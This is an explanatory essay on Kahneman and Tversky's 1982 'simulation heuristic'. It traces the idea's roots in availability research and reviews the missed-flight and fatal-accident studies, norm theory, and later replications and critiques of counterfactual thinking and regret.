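# Kahneman and Tversky's "The Simulation Heuristic" (1982): Origin and Original Claims

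## Where the idea came from and how it differs from availability

The simulation heuristic is a mental shortcut for judging what will happen, what might have happened and what caused what. Someone who uses it builds a rough mental model of a situation, runs it, and judges an outcome more likely the more easily the model produces it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the shortcut in *The simulation heuristic* (1982), an eight-page book chapter that mixes a few small experiments with a larger amount of conjecture.

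Kahneman (1934–2024) and Tversky (1937–1996) began working together in 1969, and in the early 1970s both were at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Johnson-Laird (2024), in *Kahneman, Tversky, and Kahneman-Tversky*, recalls that psychologists and economists of the time more or less assumed that people were rational. They accepted that people made mistakes, but thought people judged chances roughly as probability theory prescribes. Kahneman and Tversky spent a decade collecting evidence against this view, and Kahneman received the Nobel prize in economics for work of this kind in 2002, after Tversky's death. "The Simulation Heuristic" came late in their partnership. Kahneman had moved to Vancouver in 1978 while Tversky was at Stanford, and Johnson-Laird thinks the distance was the main reason their regular collaboration ended.

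### Heuristics and availability

Kahneman and Tversky used "heuristic" to mean a way of answering a hard question by making an easier assessment. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the example that people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This works because distant objects usually look blurrier, but on a hazy day it makes everything seem too far away. They proposed that people judge probability by similar rules, which are useful most of the time but lead to predictable errors. They never defined the term much more precisely. Keren and Teigen (2004), in *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach*, suggest that the vagueness was deliberate, and note that it left open whether people choose to apply a heuristic or do so automatically.

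The simulation heuristic grew out of the availability heuristic. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Common things are generally easier to think of than rare ones, so ease is a reasonable clue. But other things also affect ease, which leads to errors in judgment.

In their best-known demonstration of availability, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a word picked at random from an English text, leaving out words of one or two letters, is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people find it easier to think of words like "road" than words like "car", and they answer that R comes first more often. In fact it is more common in third place. The 152 participants judged five consonants (K, L, N, R and V), all chosen because they are more common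 in the third position. Of these participants, 105 favoured the first position for a majority of the letters, and the median guess was that each letter was twice as common there. The size of the error may depend on this choice of letters. Keren and Teigen cite a 1998 work by Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer in which people estimated letter frequencies better than the demonstration implies.

The R-word problem usually serves as the standard example of retrieval, meaning the recall of instances from memory, and Tversky and Kahneman described it that way in 1974. In their 1973 paper, however, they put it in the section on construction, meaning the production of examples that meet a requirement, because the participant works from a rule ("starts with R"). They conceded in a footnote that such word problems are also retrieval problems, since the words are already in memory, so the distinction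 between retrieval and construction was unclear from the start.

Another study in the same paper is a clearer example of retrieval. People listened to a list of 39 names, with 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly judged that the more famous sex had more names on the list. Other listeners, asked to write down the names, remembered more of the famous ones (12.3 on average, against 8.4 of the others).

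For construction the clearest example is a problem about committees. How many different committees of two can a group of ten people form? There are ten choices for one seat and nine for the other, and the order doesn't matter, so the answer is 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. For committees of eight the answer is also 45, because every choice of eight members is a choice of two people to leave out. Intuition disagrees. The median estimates that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 were 70 committees of two and 20 committees of eight. (Nobody gave both numbers: the original experiment divided 118 people into four groups, and the sizes two and eight went to different groups.)

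Their explanation is that small committees are easier to imagine. It is easy to see that ten people split into five separate pairs, but any two committees of eight drawn from those ten share at least six members, which makes them hard to tell apart. This explanation is plausible, and the same pattern appeared when another 178 people estimated how many ways a bus could stop at some of ten stations. But the experiment measured only people's estimates, not how easily they could imagine a committee, whereas the study of names had at least measured recall.

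### From the 1973 paper to the 1982 chapter

Remembering past committees would not help with the problem of the ten people, but that problem at least has a correct answer to compare the estimates with. The last part of the 1973 paper moves on to events without one, such as whether a particular couple will divorce. Tversky and Kahneman described two ways to approach this question. One can search memory for similar couples and see how many of them divorced. Or one can try to invent a story that leads from the couple's present life to a divorce, and judge the likelihood of divorce by how plausible the story is or how easily it came to mind. They called such a story a scenario, and thought that people use scenarios above all when an event seems too unusual to judge from past cases.

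That is already most of the later idea, though it was speculation at the end of a paper whose ten studies were about other things. Tversky and Kahneman kept it in their next piece of work, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, an August 1973 report for the US Navy and a forerunner of the 1974 article. The report's abstract defines availability as covering "instances or scenarios". The 1974 article kept a section on what it called imaginability, with the committees and the example of an expedition whose risks people judge by imagining what could go wrong. But the experiments of these years dealt mostly with recall, as they later admitted.

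*The Simulation Heuristic* exists in two versions. Kahneman and Tversky (1981) first wrote it as Technical Report No. 5, dated 13 May 1981, under a contract with the US Office of Naval Research. The book chapter followed in 1982, and its opening paragraphs match the report's apart from small changes in grammar and punctuation. Some accounts date the first public presentation of the idea to a 1979 lecture, but the technical report does not mention one.

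### How a mental simulation works

Kahneman and Tversky started from what they called "a common introspection" that people often seem to answer questions about events by running something like a simulation model. This is an appeal to the reader's own experience, and no experiment supports the general picture.

To run a simulation, a person first sets the starting conditions, either leaving them as they are in reality or changing them to include some special circumstance. The person then either leaves the outcome open, to see what the model produces, or fixes it in advance and looks for a path to it from the starting conditions. Running the model sometimes produces a story with a beginning and an end, but Kahneman and Tversky took the real output to be an impression of how easily the model could produce different outcomes, given where it started and how it works.

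The person then makes a double inference. They judge the model's propensity (its tendency to produce an outcome) by how easily they reached that outcome, then assume the real situation has the same propensity. Either step can fail. A likely outcome can be hard to imagine even for someone who understands the situation very well, and a bad model based on poor understanding can still run very smoothly.

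To clarify the idea of propensity, Kahneman and Tversky compared mental simulation to Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability by running a random process many times and counting how often an outcome occurs. For example, a bank that wants to know how often its queue will reach the door can write a program in which customers arrive at random, simulate 1,000 days, and count the days on which the queue gets that long. If this happens on 120 days, the estimate is 12%. In general, k hits in n runs give an estimate of k/n, with a typical error of about √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true probability. Here the error is about one percentage point, and more runs would reduce it.

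The comparison holds in one respect. The bank learns very little from a single simulated day and needs the model's tendency over all the runs, and Kahneman and Tversky wanted to say the same about mental simulation. Otherwise the comparison is quite loose. A Monte Carlo run yields a frequency, while ease is a feeling, with no unit and no rule for converting it into a percentage. And when the target is fixed in advance, the person is searching for a route to one outcome rather than sampling outcomes. It may be very easy to find a way for the queue to reach the door, but that ease doesn't show on what share of days it would.

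The mind may not have to complete a run at all. In the 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman had argued that people can sense how easy a mental task would be without doing it, as one can tell that a puzzle is hard before solving it. Some of their evidence came from a study in which 42 people saw grids of nine letters and had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from each in two minutes. Across sixteen grids, the average guesses correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words that people actually produced, though they noted that the guessers may have made a few quick words and extrapolated. Keren and Teigen cite 1991 experiments on recall by Schwarz and colleagues, in which people's judgments depended more on how easily they recalled examples than on how many they recalled. If simulation works similarly, it is wrong to describe its output as a count of successful runs.

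Keren and Teigen make a more basic complaint, that the word "simulation" does not by itself specify what makes one model easier to run than another. Unless that is explained, almost any judgment could pass for the result of an easy simulation. Kahneman and Tversky would probably have agreed, since they called their understanding of the rules "still rudimentary" and thought the main job was to find out what constrains people's imagination.

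### A branch of availability

Kahneman and Tversky treated simulation as a kind of availability, not as a separate heuristic for imagination. They introduced it "to advance the study of availability for construction", which they contrasted with recall. The chapter's place in Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky's collection *Judgment under uncertainty* is consistent with this, since it closes the part on availability, which opens with the 1973 paper. Keren and Teigen report the description of simulation as a "subspecies of availability", which seems right.

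People use ease as evidence in both recall and simulation. In recall, they naturally judge how common something is by how easily they remember instances they have met or heard of. In simulation, they judge what a particular situation can produce by how easily they can imagine a course of events in a model of it. They can therefore use simulation to judge events that have no precedent and events that never took place. Simulation is also narrower than construction, since people who make up committees of two construct examples without imagining how events unfold from a set of conditions.

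Towards the end of the text, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the deliberate manipulation of mental models in prediction and planning is important enough to deserve the label of "a distinctive simulation heuristic". The word "deliberate" marks a change from their Navy report of August 1973, where they compared heuristics to perception and held that people have little control over the impressions that heuristics produce. People decide to work out a scenario step by step, so simulation has a claim to its own name even though it belongs to the availability family.

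### Five uses of simulation

Kahneman and Tversky listed five kinds of judgment in which they thought simulation plays a part, each with examples of their own.

1. Prediction. Two people whom you know well, but who have never met, are about to meet. Will they get on, or will they "grate on one another"? The starting conditions are realistic and the outcome is open.
2. The probability of a specified event. How likely is it that the United States will intervene with armed force in the next decade to secure the oilfields of Saudi Arabia? Here there is a target, and the question is how easily a realistic model of international politics can get to it.
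3. Conditional probability. If civil war breaks out in Saudi Arabia, what will follow? The person has to put the war into the model before running it.
4. Counterfactual assessment, which concerns imagined alternatives to what has already happened. How close did Hitler's scientists come to building an atom bomb? If they had had one in February 1945, would the war have ended differently? A more everyday example is the thought that a woman could have coped with her job if her child had not been ill.
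5. Causality. To test whether A caused B, one removes A in imagination and checks whether B still happens. Someone who insists that a couple would have quarrelled even if she had never mentioned his mother is reporting the result of such a test. One can also ask whether A made B much more likely, or even inevitable.

In the civil war example, Kahneman and Tversky noticed but did not resolve the question of how much of the model one should change before running it. One could take Saudi Arabia as it is, add a civil war, and alter only what consistency requires. Or one could ask what conditions would make a civil war unsurprising, such as a split in the army or a bankrupt treasury, and add those too. The two approaches can easily give different answers, since a country that was already falling apart may behave quite differently once the fighting starts. The fuller revision is the one consistent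 with probability theory, because learning that a war has broken out is also evidence about the conditions that led to it. Experiments would be needed to show which revision people actually make, and the 1981 text reports none on this question.

The same goes for most of the list. Kahneman and Tversky presented it as a set of activities in which simulation "appears to be involved", and supported it almost entirely with examples. They ran experiments only on counterfactual judgments, and were especially interested in how people come to feel that something almost happened.

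## The missed flight: why a near miss is more upsetting

To study this feeling, Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story about two travellers. Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees have tickets for different flights scheduled to leave at the same time. They share a limousine from town, get stuck in a traffic jam, and reach the airport 30 minutes after the scheduled departure time. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time. Mr. Tees learns that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Kahneman and Tversky asked people which man was more upset.

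Among the students who answered, 96% said Mr. Tees would be more upset. Kahneman and Tversky expected this to surprise no one. They wanted to know why the answer seems so obvious when the two men are in the same position.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that Mr. Tees is more upset because catching his flight was somehow more "possible" for him. In their account, both men run a mental simulation to test how close they came. Mr. Tees only has to imagine arriving five minutes earlier, while Mr. Crane has to imagine arriving half an hour earlier. Kahneman and Tversky ruled out two other explanations. The loss can't explain the difference, since both men missed their planes. Disappointment, in the usual sense of getting less than one expected, can't explain it either, because both men sat in the same traffic and expected to miss their flights.

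This argument works only if it covers every possible explanation, and it misses at least one. When Mr. Tees hears that his flight was delayed, he may hope that he can still catch it, until he hears how long the delay was. If so, their expectations did differ briefly, because Mr. Crane never has that hope. Probably few of the students had this in mind, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

### What makes a miss close

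Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, examined closeness through the word "almost", following a remark by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. A traveller who reaches the gate just after the plane has left would naturally say "I almost caught the flight", but one who arrives half an hour after it has left would not. A world in which the traveller arrives five minutes earlier seems closer to the real world than one in which she arrives half an hour earlier.

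Mr. Tees comes to see himself as having almost caught his plane only after he learns when it left. He was exactly as late as Mr. Crane, and nothing in the story suggests, when the limousine leaves town, that his flight is more likely to run late. This fits the main idea of norm theory, that people judge an event against alternatives that come to mind afterwards, and not only against what they expected.

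Kahneman and Tversky also thought it odd that Mr. Crane, who can presumably imagine unicorns, should find it hard to imagine a journey that took half an hour less. They took this as a sign that there are "constraints on the freedom of fantasy". Presumably Mr. Crane can picture the faster journey, but cannot easily see it as something that might have happened that day.

Close alternatives seem to affect judgments of probability as well as feelings. Xie and Beck (2022), in *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality*, describe work by Karl Halvor Teigen in which two people walk down a path together and an icicle hits one of them. Participants often judged that the one who escaped had been more likely to be hit. This is clearly a mistake, and the kind we would expect if people inferred likelihood from a vivid alternative.

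### Counterfactual emotions

Kahneman and Tversky hoped that the rules of mental simulation would help explain what they called counterfactual emotions, which depend on comparing reality with what might or should have been. Their examples were frustration, regret, and some cases of indignation, grief and envy. Grief doesn't always involve an imagined alternative, but it does when a widower keeps thinking that his wife could have seen a doctor sooner.

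In their explanation, Kahneman and Tversky borrowed the idea of an adaptation level from research on perception. This is the level that feels neutral to someone, so that things above it seem large or good and things below it seem small or bad. They proposed that in a counterfactual emotion the neutral level is higher than reality, as if the better things that could have happened had been averaged into it. The easier one of these possibilities is to simulate, the more weight it gets.

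Kahneman and Tversky gave no formula, but a simple one can illustrate the idea. If reality has value v, and a better alternative has value a and weight w, then the neutral level is wa + (1 − w)v, and reality falls short of it by w(a − v). In an invented example, catching the flight is worth 100 and missing it is worth 0. The alternative has a weight of 0.4 for Mr. Tees, who can easily imagine it, and 0.1 for Mr. Crane. Mr. Tees then compares his situation with a level of 40 and Mr. Crane with a level of 10, so the same missed flight feels four times as bad to Mr. Tees.

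The arithmetic also helps to explain Kahneman and Tversky's remark that the imagined alternative "functions as would an expectation". Suppose a third traveller had believed he had a 40% chance of catching his plane. He would have expected 40, on average, so missing the plane would leave him 40 short, just like Mr. Tees. The third traveller's weight is a probability he believed in beforehand, while Mr. Tees's is the ease of imagining success after he knows he has failed. This is presumably why they could call Mr. Tees "more disappointed" only a few lines after ruling out disappointment as the explanation.

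Keren and Teigen's criticism of simulation also applies to this model. The model does not specify its weights, so a researcher can choose them after seeing who is more upset.

### What the 96% can show

Kahneman and Tversky did not give a sample size for this question in the 1981 report. Kahneman and Miller reprinted the question with the travellers renamed Mr. C and Mr. D, and reported the same 96% to 4% split among 138 respondents. They credited the result to the 1982 chapter, so these respondents are probably the original students. If so, only five or six of them chose the other man, and the sample was too large for the result to be a fluke.

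The format of the question is a bigger concern, because the students had to choose one of the two men and could not answer that both would be equally upset. Two studies from Barcelona show that this can matter a great deal. *Counterfactual Reasoning Deficits in Schizophrenia Patients* (Contreras, Albacete and colleagues, 2016) and *Symptomatic Remission and Counterfactual Reasoning in Schizophrenia* (Albacete, Contreras and colleagues, 2017) compared patients with healthy hospital employees, using a short test that includes two near misses. Each question has a third option, "same/can't tell".

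In one question, a mugger attacks Janet very near her house, another attacks Susan much further from hers, and respondents choose who is more upset. Of the 84 employees in the 2017 study, 22 chose Janet, 7 chose Susan, and 55 chose "same/can't tell". Only about a quarter of the whole group chose Janet, so the 76% she received among people who picked a woman overstates how widely the intuition was shared. In the 2016 study, 21 of 40 employees chose "same/can't tell".

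The other question is more like the missed flight, and its results supported the intuition much more strongly. Jack misses his train by five minutes and Ed misses his by more than an hour, and participants chose who spends more time thinking about it. In the later study 59 of the 84 employees chose Jack, and in the earlier one 35 of the 40 did. So the forced choice probably doesn't fully explain the answer about Mr. Tees, though thinking about a missed train is not quite the same as being upset about it.

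The patients chose Jack less often than the employees did, at 58% in the later study and 65% in the earlier one. But in the later study the patients chose Janet more often than the employees did (38% against 26%), so these results don't show that schizophrenia simply weakens people's sense of a near miss.

"Upset" is also vague because it can mean regret or disappointment. FitzGibbon, Putt and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Experience of regret is unaffected by concurrent working memory load*. People feel regret when they compare what happened with what would have happened if they had acted differently. Disappointment also involves a better alternative, but not necessarily one that depended on their actions. Mr. Tees might regret not leaving home earlier, or he might just be disappointed that the traffic didn't clear sooner, and the students' answers don't show which. Later researchers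 have nevertheless cited the story as evidence about regret. For example, Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, cite it for the belief that people regret missing a flight by five minutes more than missing it by an hour.

Kahneman and Tversky did not measure how easily anyone could imagine either man catching his flight. They inferred the difference in ease from the story and from the answers that difference was supposed to explain.

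Kahneman and Tversky partly answered these worries by saying that they were studying the "emotional script" for the situation, meaning a shared understanding of how people in it would feel. Asking students about two strangers is a reasonable way to study that, and 96% agreement is good evidence that the script exists. But the idea of a raised neutral level is about what people actually feel, and a script cannot establish that, since nearly everyone could share the same mistaken belief about near misses.

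### Later studies of near misses

There seems to be no direct replication of the Crane and Tees question. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) replicates three experiments on a related effect, in which people expect more regret after unusual actions than after routine ones.

The closest later experiment is probably one that Neal Roese and James Olson published in 1996, which Xie and Beck describe. Participants read about a traveller who misses a plane, then wrote down their thoughts. One group read that the plane had left five minutes ago, and another that it had left on schedule an hour ago. Those who read about the five-minute miss were more likely to write about how things could have gone differently. Unlike the original study, this experiment measured thoughts about alternatives and didn't ask readers to compare two men, but it didn't show that those thoughts make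 anyone more upset.

Xie and Beck tested whether people also reason in the other direction, inferring how close a traveller came to catching a flight from whether the traveller talks about what might have been. In their first experiment, 42 students read about two travellers who had missed planes. One talked about what might have been, and the other only described what had happened. When asked who had come closer to catching the flight, 33 students chose the first traveller. But when another 80 students read about just one traveller, who talked about what might have been, 53 thought the plane had left an hour before he arrived and only 27 thought it had left five minutes before. Some explained that planes usually leave on time. The inference seems fairly weak without a second traveller for contrast.

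Near misses also affect how outsiders judge a misfortune. In a 1986 study by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, which Kahneman and Miller summarise, participants who believed they were helping to inform victim compensation boards read about a man who survived a plane crash in a remote area but died of exposure on his way to safety. Those who read that he got within a quarter of a mile of safety recommended significantly more compensation for his family than those who read that he got within 75 miles. This supports the idea that a death seems more unfair when it is easier to imagine the person surviving. But participants may also have felt that a man who nearly reached safety had struggled harder and so deserved more.

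The best-known evidence comes from the 1992 Summer Olympics. In *When less is more*, Medvec, Madey and Gilovich (1995) found that bronze medallists tended to look happier than silver medallists. Undergraduates rated footage of the athletes from 1 (agony) to 10 (ecstasy). According to LAist, silver medallists averaged 4.8 just after the result and 4.3 at the medal ceremony, while bronze medallists averaged 7.1 and 5.7.

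The proposed reason is that silver medallists compare themselves with the winner, whereas bronze medallists think of finishing without a medal. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that silver medallists focused more on what they "almost" did and bronze medallists on what they "at least" did, and that a study of a state-level competition confirmed this. The idea of a neutral level can be extended to medallists. An easily imagined gold raises that level above silver, and an easily imagined fourth place lowers it below bronze.

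But the Olympics lack the controls that made the flight story useful. Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees had the same expectations, while many silver medallists probably arrived with higher hopes than the bronze medallists did, so some of their unhappiness may be ordinary disappointment. In some knock-out sports, the silver medallist has also just lost a match, while the bronze medallist has just won one. Scientific American reports that in a 2006 study by David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham, athletes who showed real enjoyment at the end of their match tended to show it again on the podium, and those who hadn't tended not to, although most of them smiled. Athletes' moods at the ceremony may therefore just carry over from their last match.

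None of this shows whether people who narrowly miss something feel as bad as others expect. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues tested this with subway riders in *Looking forward to looking backward* (2004). Riders predicted that they would feel much more regret if they missed a train narrowly than if they missed it by a wide margin. But according to Fernandez-Duque and Landers, riders who had narrowly missed a train reported no more regret than those who had missed it by a wide margin. A contest with students gave a similar result. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

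This is the most direct challenge to the script, though it may not apply to flights. Missing a subway train usually means a wait of a few minutes, and in the formula above, a small loss makes the difference between a near and a wide miss small too, whatever the weights. But the riders knew how little they stood to lose, and they still predicted a difference that did not appear.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers thought the contest result might be due to a consolation prize, which could have made losing feel like a small win, so they ran a similar game without one. Participants made two attempts to put seven household products in order of price, and bet on one attempt for a chance to win $10. Some then learned that their other attempt was right (a narrow loss), and some that both were wrong (a wide loss). Others only imagined these results. Everyone marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line.

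| Result | Average regret if real | Average regret if imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow loss | 146 mm | 104 mm |
| Wide loss | 66 mm | 69 mm |

Here a real narrow loss hurt more than people imagined it would. It also seems to have affected behaviour. In a card game afterwards, 78% of those who had actually lost narrowly declined to risk their winnings on another card, compared with about half of those who had lost by a wide margin.

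These averages leave out participants who doubted what the experimenters had told them, including 12 of the 30 in the real narrow-loss group. The doubters in that group reported less regret, averaging 95 mm. Including them would lower the group's average to about 125 mm, still well above the figure for a real wide loss.

A more serious problem is that players who lost narrowly in this game had also chosen the losing option over one that would have won. Players who lost by a wide margin had no such choice to regret. Mr. Tees never had to choose between a flight he would catch and one he would miss, so the game is better evidence about regret over decisions than about closeness in general.

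Much other research on regret also shows participants the outcome they missed. FitzGibbon and colleagues note that children reliably report regret only from the age of about five or six, in tasks where they see that another choice would have won them many more sweets or stickers. In their own experiment, 20 young women chose between two wheels of fortune while remembering either two digits or five. The heavier memory load did not reduce their regret when the rejected wheel turned out better. But the participants could see the other wheel's result on the screen, whereas Mr. Tees has to imagine his alternative, so the finding may not mean that his comparison takes little effort.

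## The fatal accident: which facts people change, and what they call the cause

The one obvious thing to change in Mr. Tees's story is when he reached the airport. Most misfortunes follow a longer series of events, and changing any one of several would have prevented them. To find out which changes come to mind, Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story about a fatal car accident and asked students how the victim's family would complete the thought "If only...".

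The victim is Mr. Jones, a 47-year-old bank executive with three children and a sick wife. On his way home he brakes hard for an amber light at a major junction, although he could easily have driven through. His family know he often does this. When the light changes he starts to cross, and a truck driven by a teenage boy under the influence of drugs charges into the junction and kills him.

Students at the University of British Columbia read one of two versions. In the route version, Jones leaves work at his usual time but drives home along the shore, because the day is exceptionally clear and he wants to enjoy the view. In the time version, he takes his usual route but leaves early to do some chores for his wife. The route version also mentions that he sometimes left early, and the time version mentions that he sometimes took the shore road, so both groups read about both possibilities.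 Kahneman and Tversky sorted the students' first answers by which fact each one changed.

| What the first answer changed | Time version | Route version |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's route | 8 | 33 |
| When he left work | 16 | 2 |
| His stopping at the amber light | 19 | 14 |
| The truck driver's presence | 18 | 13 |
| Something else | 1 | 3 |

These figures come from the 1981 technical report. The columns add up to 62 and 65, but the report's text gives group sizes of 61 and 62 and doesn't explain the four extra answers. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result.

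Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 (83%) replaced what was unusual that day with what was normal. The preference was much stronger in the route version (33 of 35) than in the time version (16 of 24). Students speaking for the family may have been reluctant to mention the early departure, because Jones left early at his wife's request. Comparing how often students made the same change in each version avoids this problem. About 51% of answers changed the route when it was unusual, and 13% when it was normal. For the departure time, the figures were 26% and 3%.

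### Downhill, uphill and horizontal changes

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished three kinds of change. A downhill change removes something surprising from a story or makes it more coherent, like sending Jones home by his usual road. An uphill change adds something unlikely, like sending him along the shore on an average day. A horizontal change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is just as likely, like having him reach the junction three seconds earlier. They reported that uphill changes were fairly rare in the students' answers and that horizontal changes never occurred.

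The terms come from cross-country skiing, where a quick run down a hill can mean a long climb back. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that psychological distance, unlike ordinary distance, depends on direction, and that an exception is closer to the norm it breaks than the norm is to the exception. A reader who hears that Jones took the shore road thinks at once of his usual road, but a reader who hears that he took his usual road has little reason to think of the shore road.

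No student wrote that Jones would have survived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although the meeting of the two vehicles was probably the least likely event in the story. Suppose that Jones took the shore road on one evening in 20, and that he had one chance in 1,000 of reaching the junction at the same moment as the truck. Both conditions were necessary for the accident. If people undid events by removing the least probable necessary condition, they would change the moment of arrival rather than the route.

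The shore road has a normal alternative, but the moment of arrival does not, because any other second would have been just as arbitrary. Kahneman and Tversky concluded only that whatever people do when they undo an event is "not perfectly correlated with prior probability".

The amber light fits the downhill rule less well. In 33 of the 127 answers, Jones drove through it, although the story says he commonly braked in such situations. By his own standards, that is an uphill change. Together with the ten answers that introduced an unusual route or time, these would make about a third of all answers uphill, too many to call rare. But the definition of an uphill change leaves open whose norm applies, and the students may have been thinking of what drivers in general do, in which case driving through would be quite normal.

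Later research suggests other reasons why people change what happened at the light. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people tend to change events that someone could control, and to change later events in a sequence rather than earlier ones. Jones chose to stop at the light, and he did so near the end of the sequence.

### The focus rule

Only 31 of the 127 answers (24%) removed the drugged driver. Kahneman and Tversky explained this with a second rule, the focus rule, which holds that people usually undo an event by changing something about the person they are attending to. The instructions had directed the students' attention to Jones and his family.

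To test the rule, they rewrote the ending to say more about the driver, whom they named Tom Searler. Tom's father finds him at home under the influence of drugs, they quarrel, and Tom grabs the car keys from the living room table and drives off. Some students completed "If only..." as Tom's relatives might, and others as Jones's relatives might. In the first group, 68% removed Tom from the scene, most often by keeping the keys off the table. Only 28% of the second group mentioned Tom. The 1981 report does not give the size of either group.

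The difference is large, but attention may not fully explain it. Only Tom's family could have put the keys away, and each group of students may have looked for something that the family they were asked about could have done.

An unpublished 1985 study by D. Read, described by Kahneman and Miller, helps to separate the effect of attention from that of control. Read showed people the hands of two card players, A and B, and asked them to complete sentences such as "A would have won if...". Most changed A's cards, although changing B's would have worked just as well. Neither player had more control over the cards than the other, so the wording of the question probably made the difference.

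### How norm theory changed the account

The skiing metaphor, with normal events in the valleys and exceptions on the peaks, suggests that what counts as normal is set before an event happens. In norm theory, Kahneman and Miller proposed that people work out what is normal after the event, from memories of similar events and from imagined alternatives.

In one of their examples, an observer in a restaurant sees a guest at the next table taste the soup and wince. A little later, another guest tastes soup from the same tureen and stifles a cry. This doesn't surprise the observer, even though she may not have expected it. The second event may remind her of the first, and the two make sense together.

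Kahneman and Miller also measured the normality of a value by dividing its availability by that of the most available value. Suppose that Jones's accident brings to mind nine drives home by the usual road and one along the shore, all equally vivid. The usual road then has a normality of 9/9 = 1, and the shore road has 1/9, or about 0.11. If two more drives along the shore come to mind, the shore road's normality rises to 3/9, and the usual road's stays at 1. Probabilities, unlike normalities, must add up to 1. If the same drives were a record of how often Jones took each road, the two extra drives would raise the shore road's share from 10% to 25% and lower the usual road's from 90% to 75%.

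In this account, an event seems abnormal when alternatives to it come to mind easily. The preference for downhill changes follows if exceptions remind people of the normal case more than the other way around. Kahneman and Miller took the Jones results as support for this.

They also added several other influences on what people change, some of which can conflict. In Read's card game, people could change the outcome by weakening the winning hand or strengthening the losing one. Very strong hands are unusual, so a preference for removing exceptions would lead people to weaken the winning hand. A significant majority strengthened the losing hand instead. Kahneman and Miller explained this by a tendency to imagine improvements rather than deteriorations. That seems reasonable, but the theory doesn't specify which tendency will prevail when the two conflict, so it can often explain a choice more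 easily than predict it.

### Replications, and people who lived through the event

Lucas Kutscher and Gilad Feldman tested the emotional side of norm theory in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, focusing on the link between unusual behaviour and regret, which researchers call the exceptionality effect. They ran two experiments, each with 342 American online participants, and registered their plans before collecting data. They didn't repeat the Jones study or ask anyone to complete "If only...".

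Two of the three results replicated very well. In one story, two men each pick up a hitchhiker who robs them. The first man regularly gives lifts, and the second almost never does. In the replication, 92% of participants expected the second man to feel more regret, compared with 88% in the study that Kahneman and Miller reported. In another story, two drivers have similar accidents, one on his regular route and the other on a route he takes only for a change of scenery. Here 81% thought the second driver would be more upset, compared with 82% originally. Participants rated the two accidents as almost equally random, so they don't seem to have thought the unusual road was more dangerous.

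The third result did not replicate. In Miller and McFarland's 1986 research, participants recommended over $100,000 more compensation for a man shot by a robber in an unfamiliar shop than for one shot in his regular shop. The original difference was 0.36 standard deviations. Kutscher and Feldman found differences of only 0.09 and 0.05, neither statistically significant. They had to reconstruct the story because Miller and McFarland had not published its exact wording, and a difference in detail may have affected the result. But two studies in *A Tale of 2 Curries* found that people awarded more money after exceptional circumstances, so the effect on compensation remains uncertain.

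However, participants in both experiments expected the man in the unfamiliar shop to feel more regret, by 0.50 and 0.56 standard deviations. These effects are medium-sized and much smaller than those for the hitchhiker and the drivers. Kutscher and Feldman point out that the hitchhiker and driver stories present both men side by side, which probably exaggerates the difference. In the robbery experiments, each participant read about only one man.

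All of these studies asked people to read stories about someone else. In eight studies reported in *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*, Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues (2007) compared readers with people who had the experience themselves, and found that the two groups imagine different changes to what happened. In a typical task, someone chooses between two envelopes, gets a difficult multiplication problem and fails to solve it in 30 seconds. Readers tend to think that she should have chosen the other envelope, while people who made the same choice and failed tend to change the problem, for example by wishing for more time.

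Motivation did not explain the difference, so people were apparently not just protecting their pride. In *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events*, Girotto (2011) reports four further studies in which people who watched someone else fail responded like those who had failed themselves. Both groups thought of other ways to solve the problem, while people who read about the failure thought of the easier task. The suggested reason is that taking part or watching engages people's attention more than reading does.

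This is a serious limitation of the Jones study, in which the students were readers answering for a bereaved family. The actor and reader studies concern small failures at puzzles, so they don't show what a grieving family would change, but they are a reason not to assume that the family would choose what the students chose.

### From undoing an event to finding its cause

Kahneman and Tversky's test of causality, in which a person imagines events without the suspected cause, is still current in cognitive science. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who suspects that seafood caused a rash, imagines not having eaten it, and considers whether the rash would have appeared anyway.

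The accident data don't fit well with the idea that people find causes in this way. Kahneman and Tversky described the driver's behaviour as the event that people would naturally see as the cause, yet three quarters of the students didn't remove him when they completed "If only...". This doesn't strictly contradict the test, because nobody asked the students what had caused the accident. The test also requires people to start with a suspected cause and judge whether removing it would have prevented the outcome, whereas "If only..." lets them change anything.

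But the data show a weakness in the test, which finds conditions that the accident depended on but can't pick out the one that people call the cause. Removing the driver prevents the accident, and so does sending Jones home by his usual road or having him drive through the amber light. All three pass the test, though few people would say that the shore road caused Jones's death in the way that the driver did.

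The test can also reject real causes. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, discuss a well-known case from philosophy in which Billy and Suzy throw stones that hit a bottle at exactly the same moment. Intuitively, both of them broke the bottle, but neither throw passes the test, because the other stone alone would have broken it.

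Kahneman and Miller thought that when two factors are equally powerful, people give more causal weight to the one they can more easily imagine otherwise. They used this to explain why people often blame victims of violence. Accounts of an attack tend to treat the attacker's actions as given, so the victim's actions are easier to imagine otherwise. They added that questions about the attacker's punishment should put the blame back on the attacker, where it belongs.

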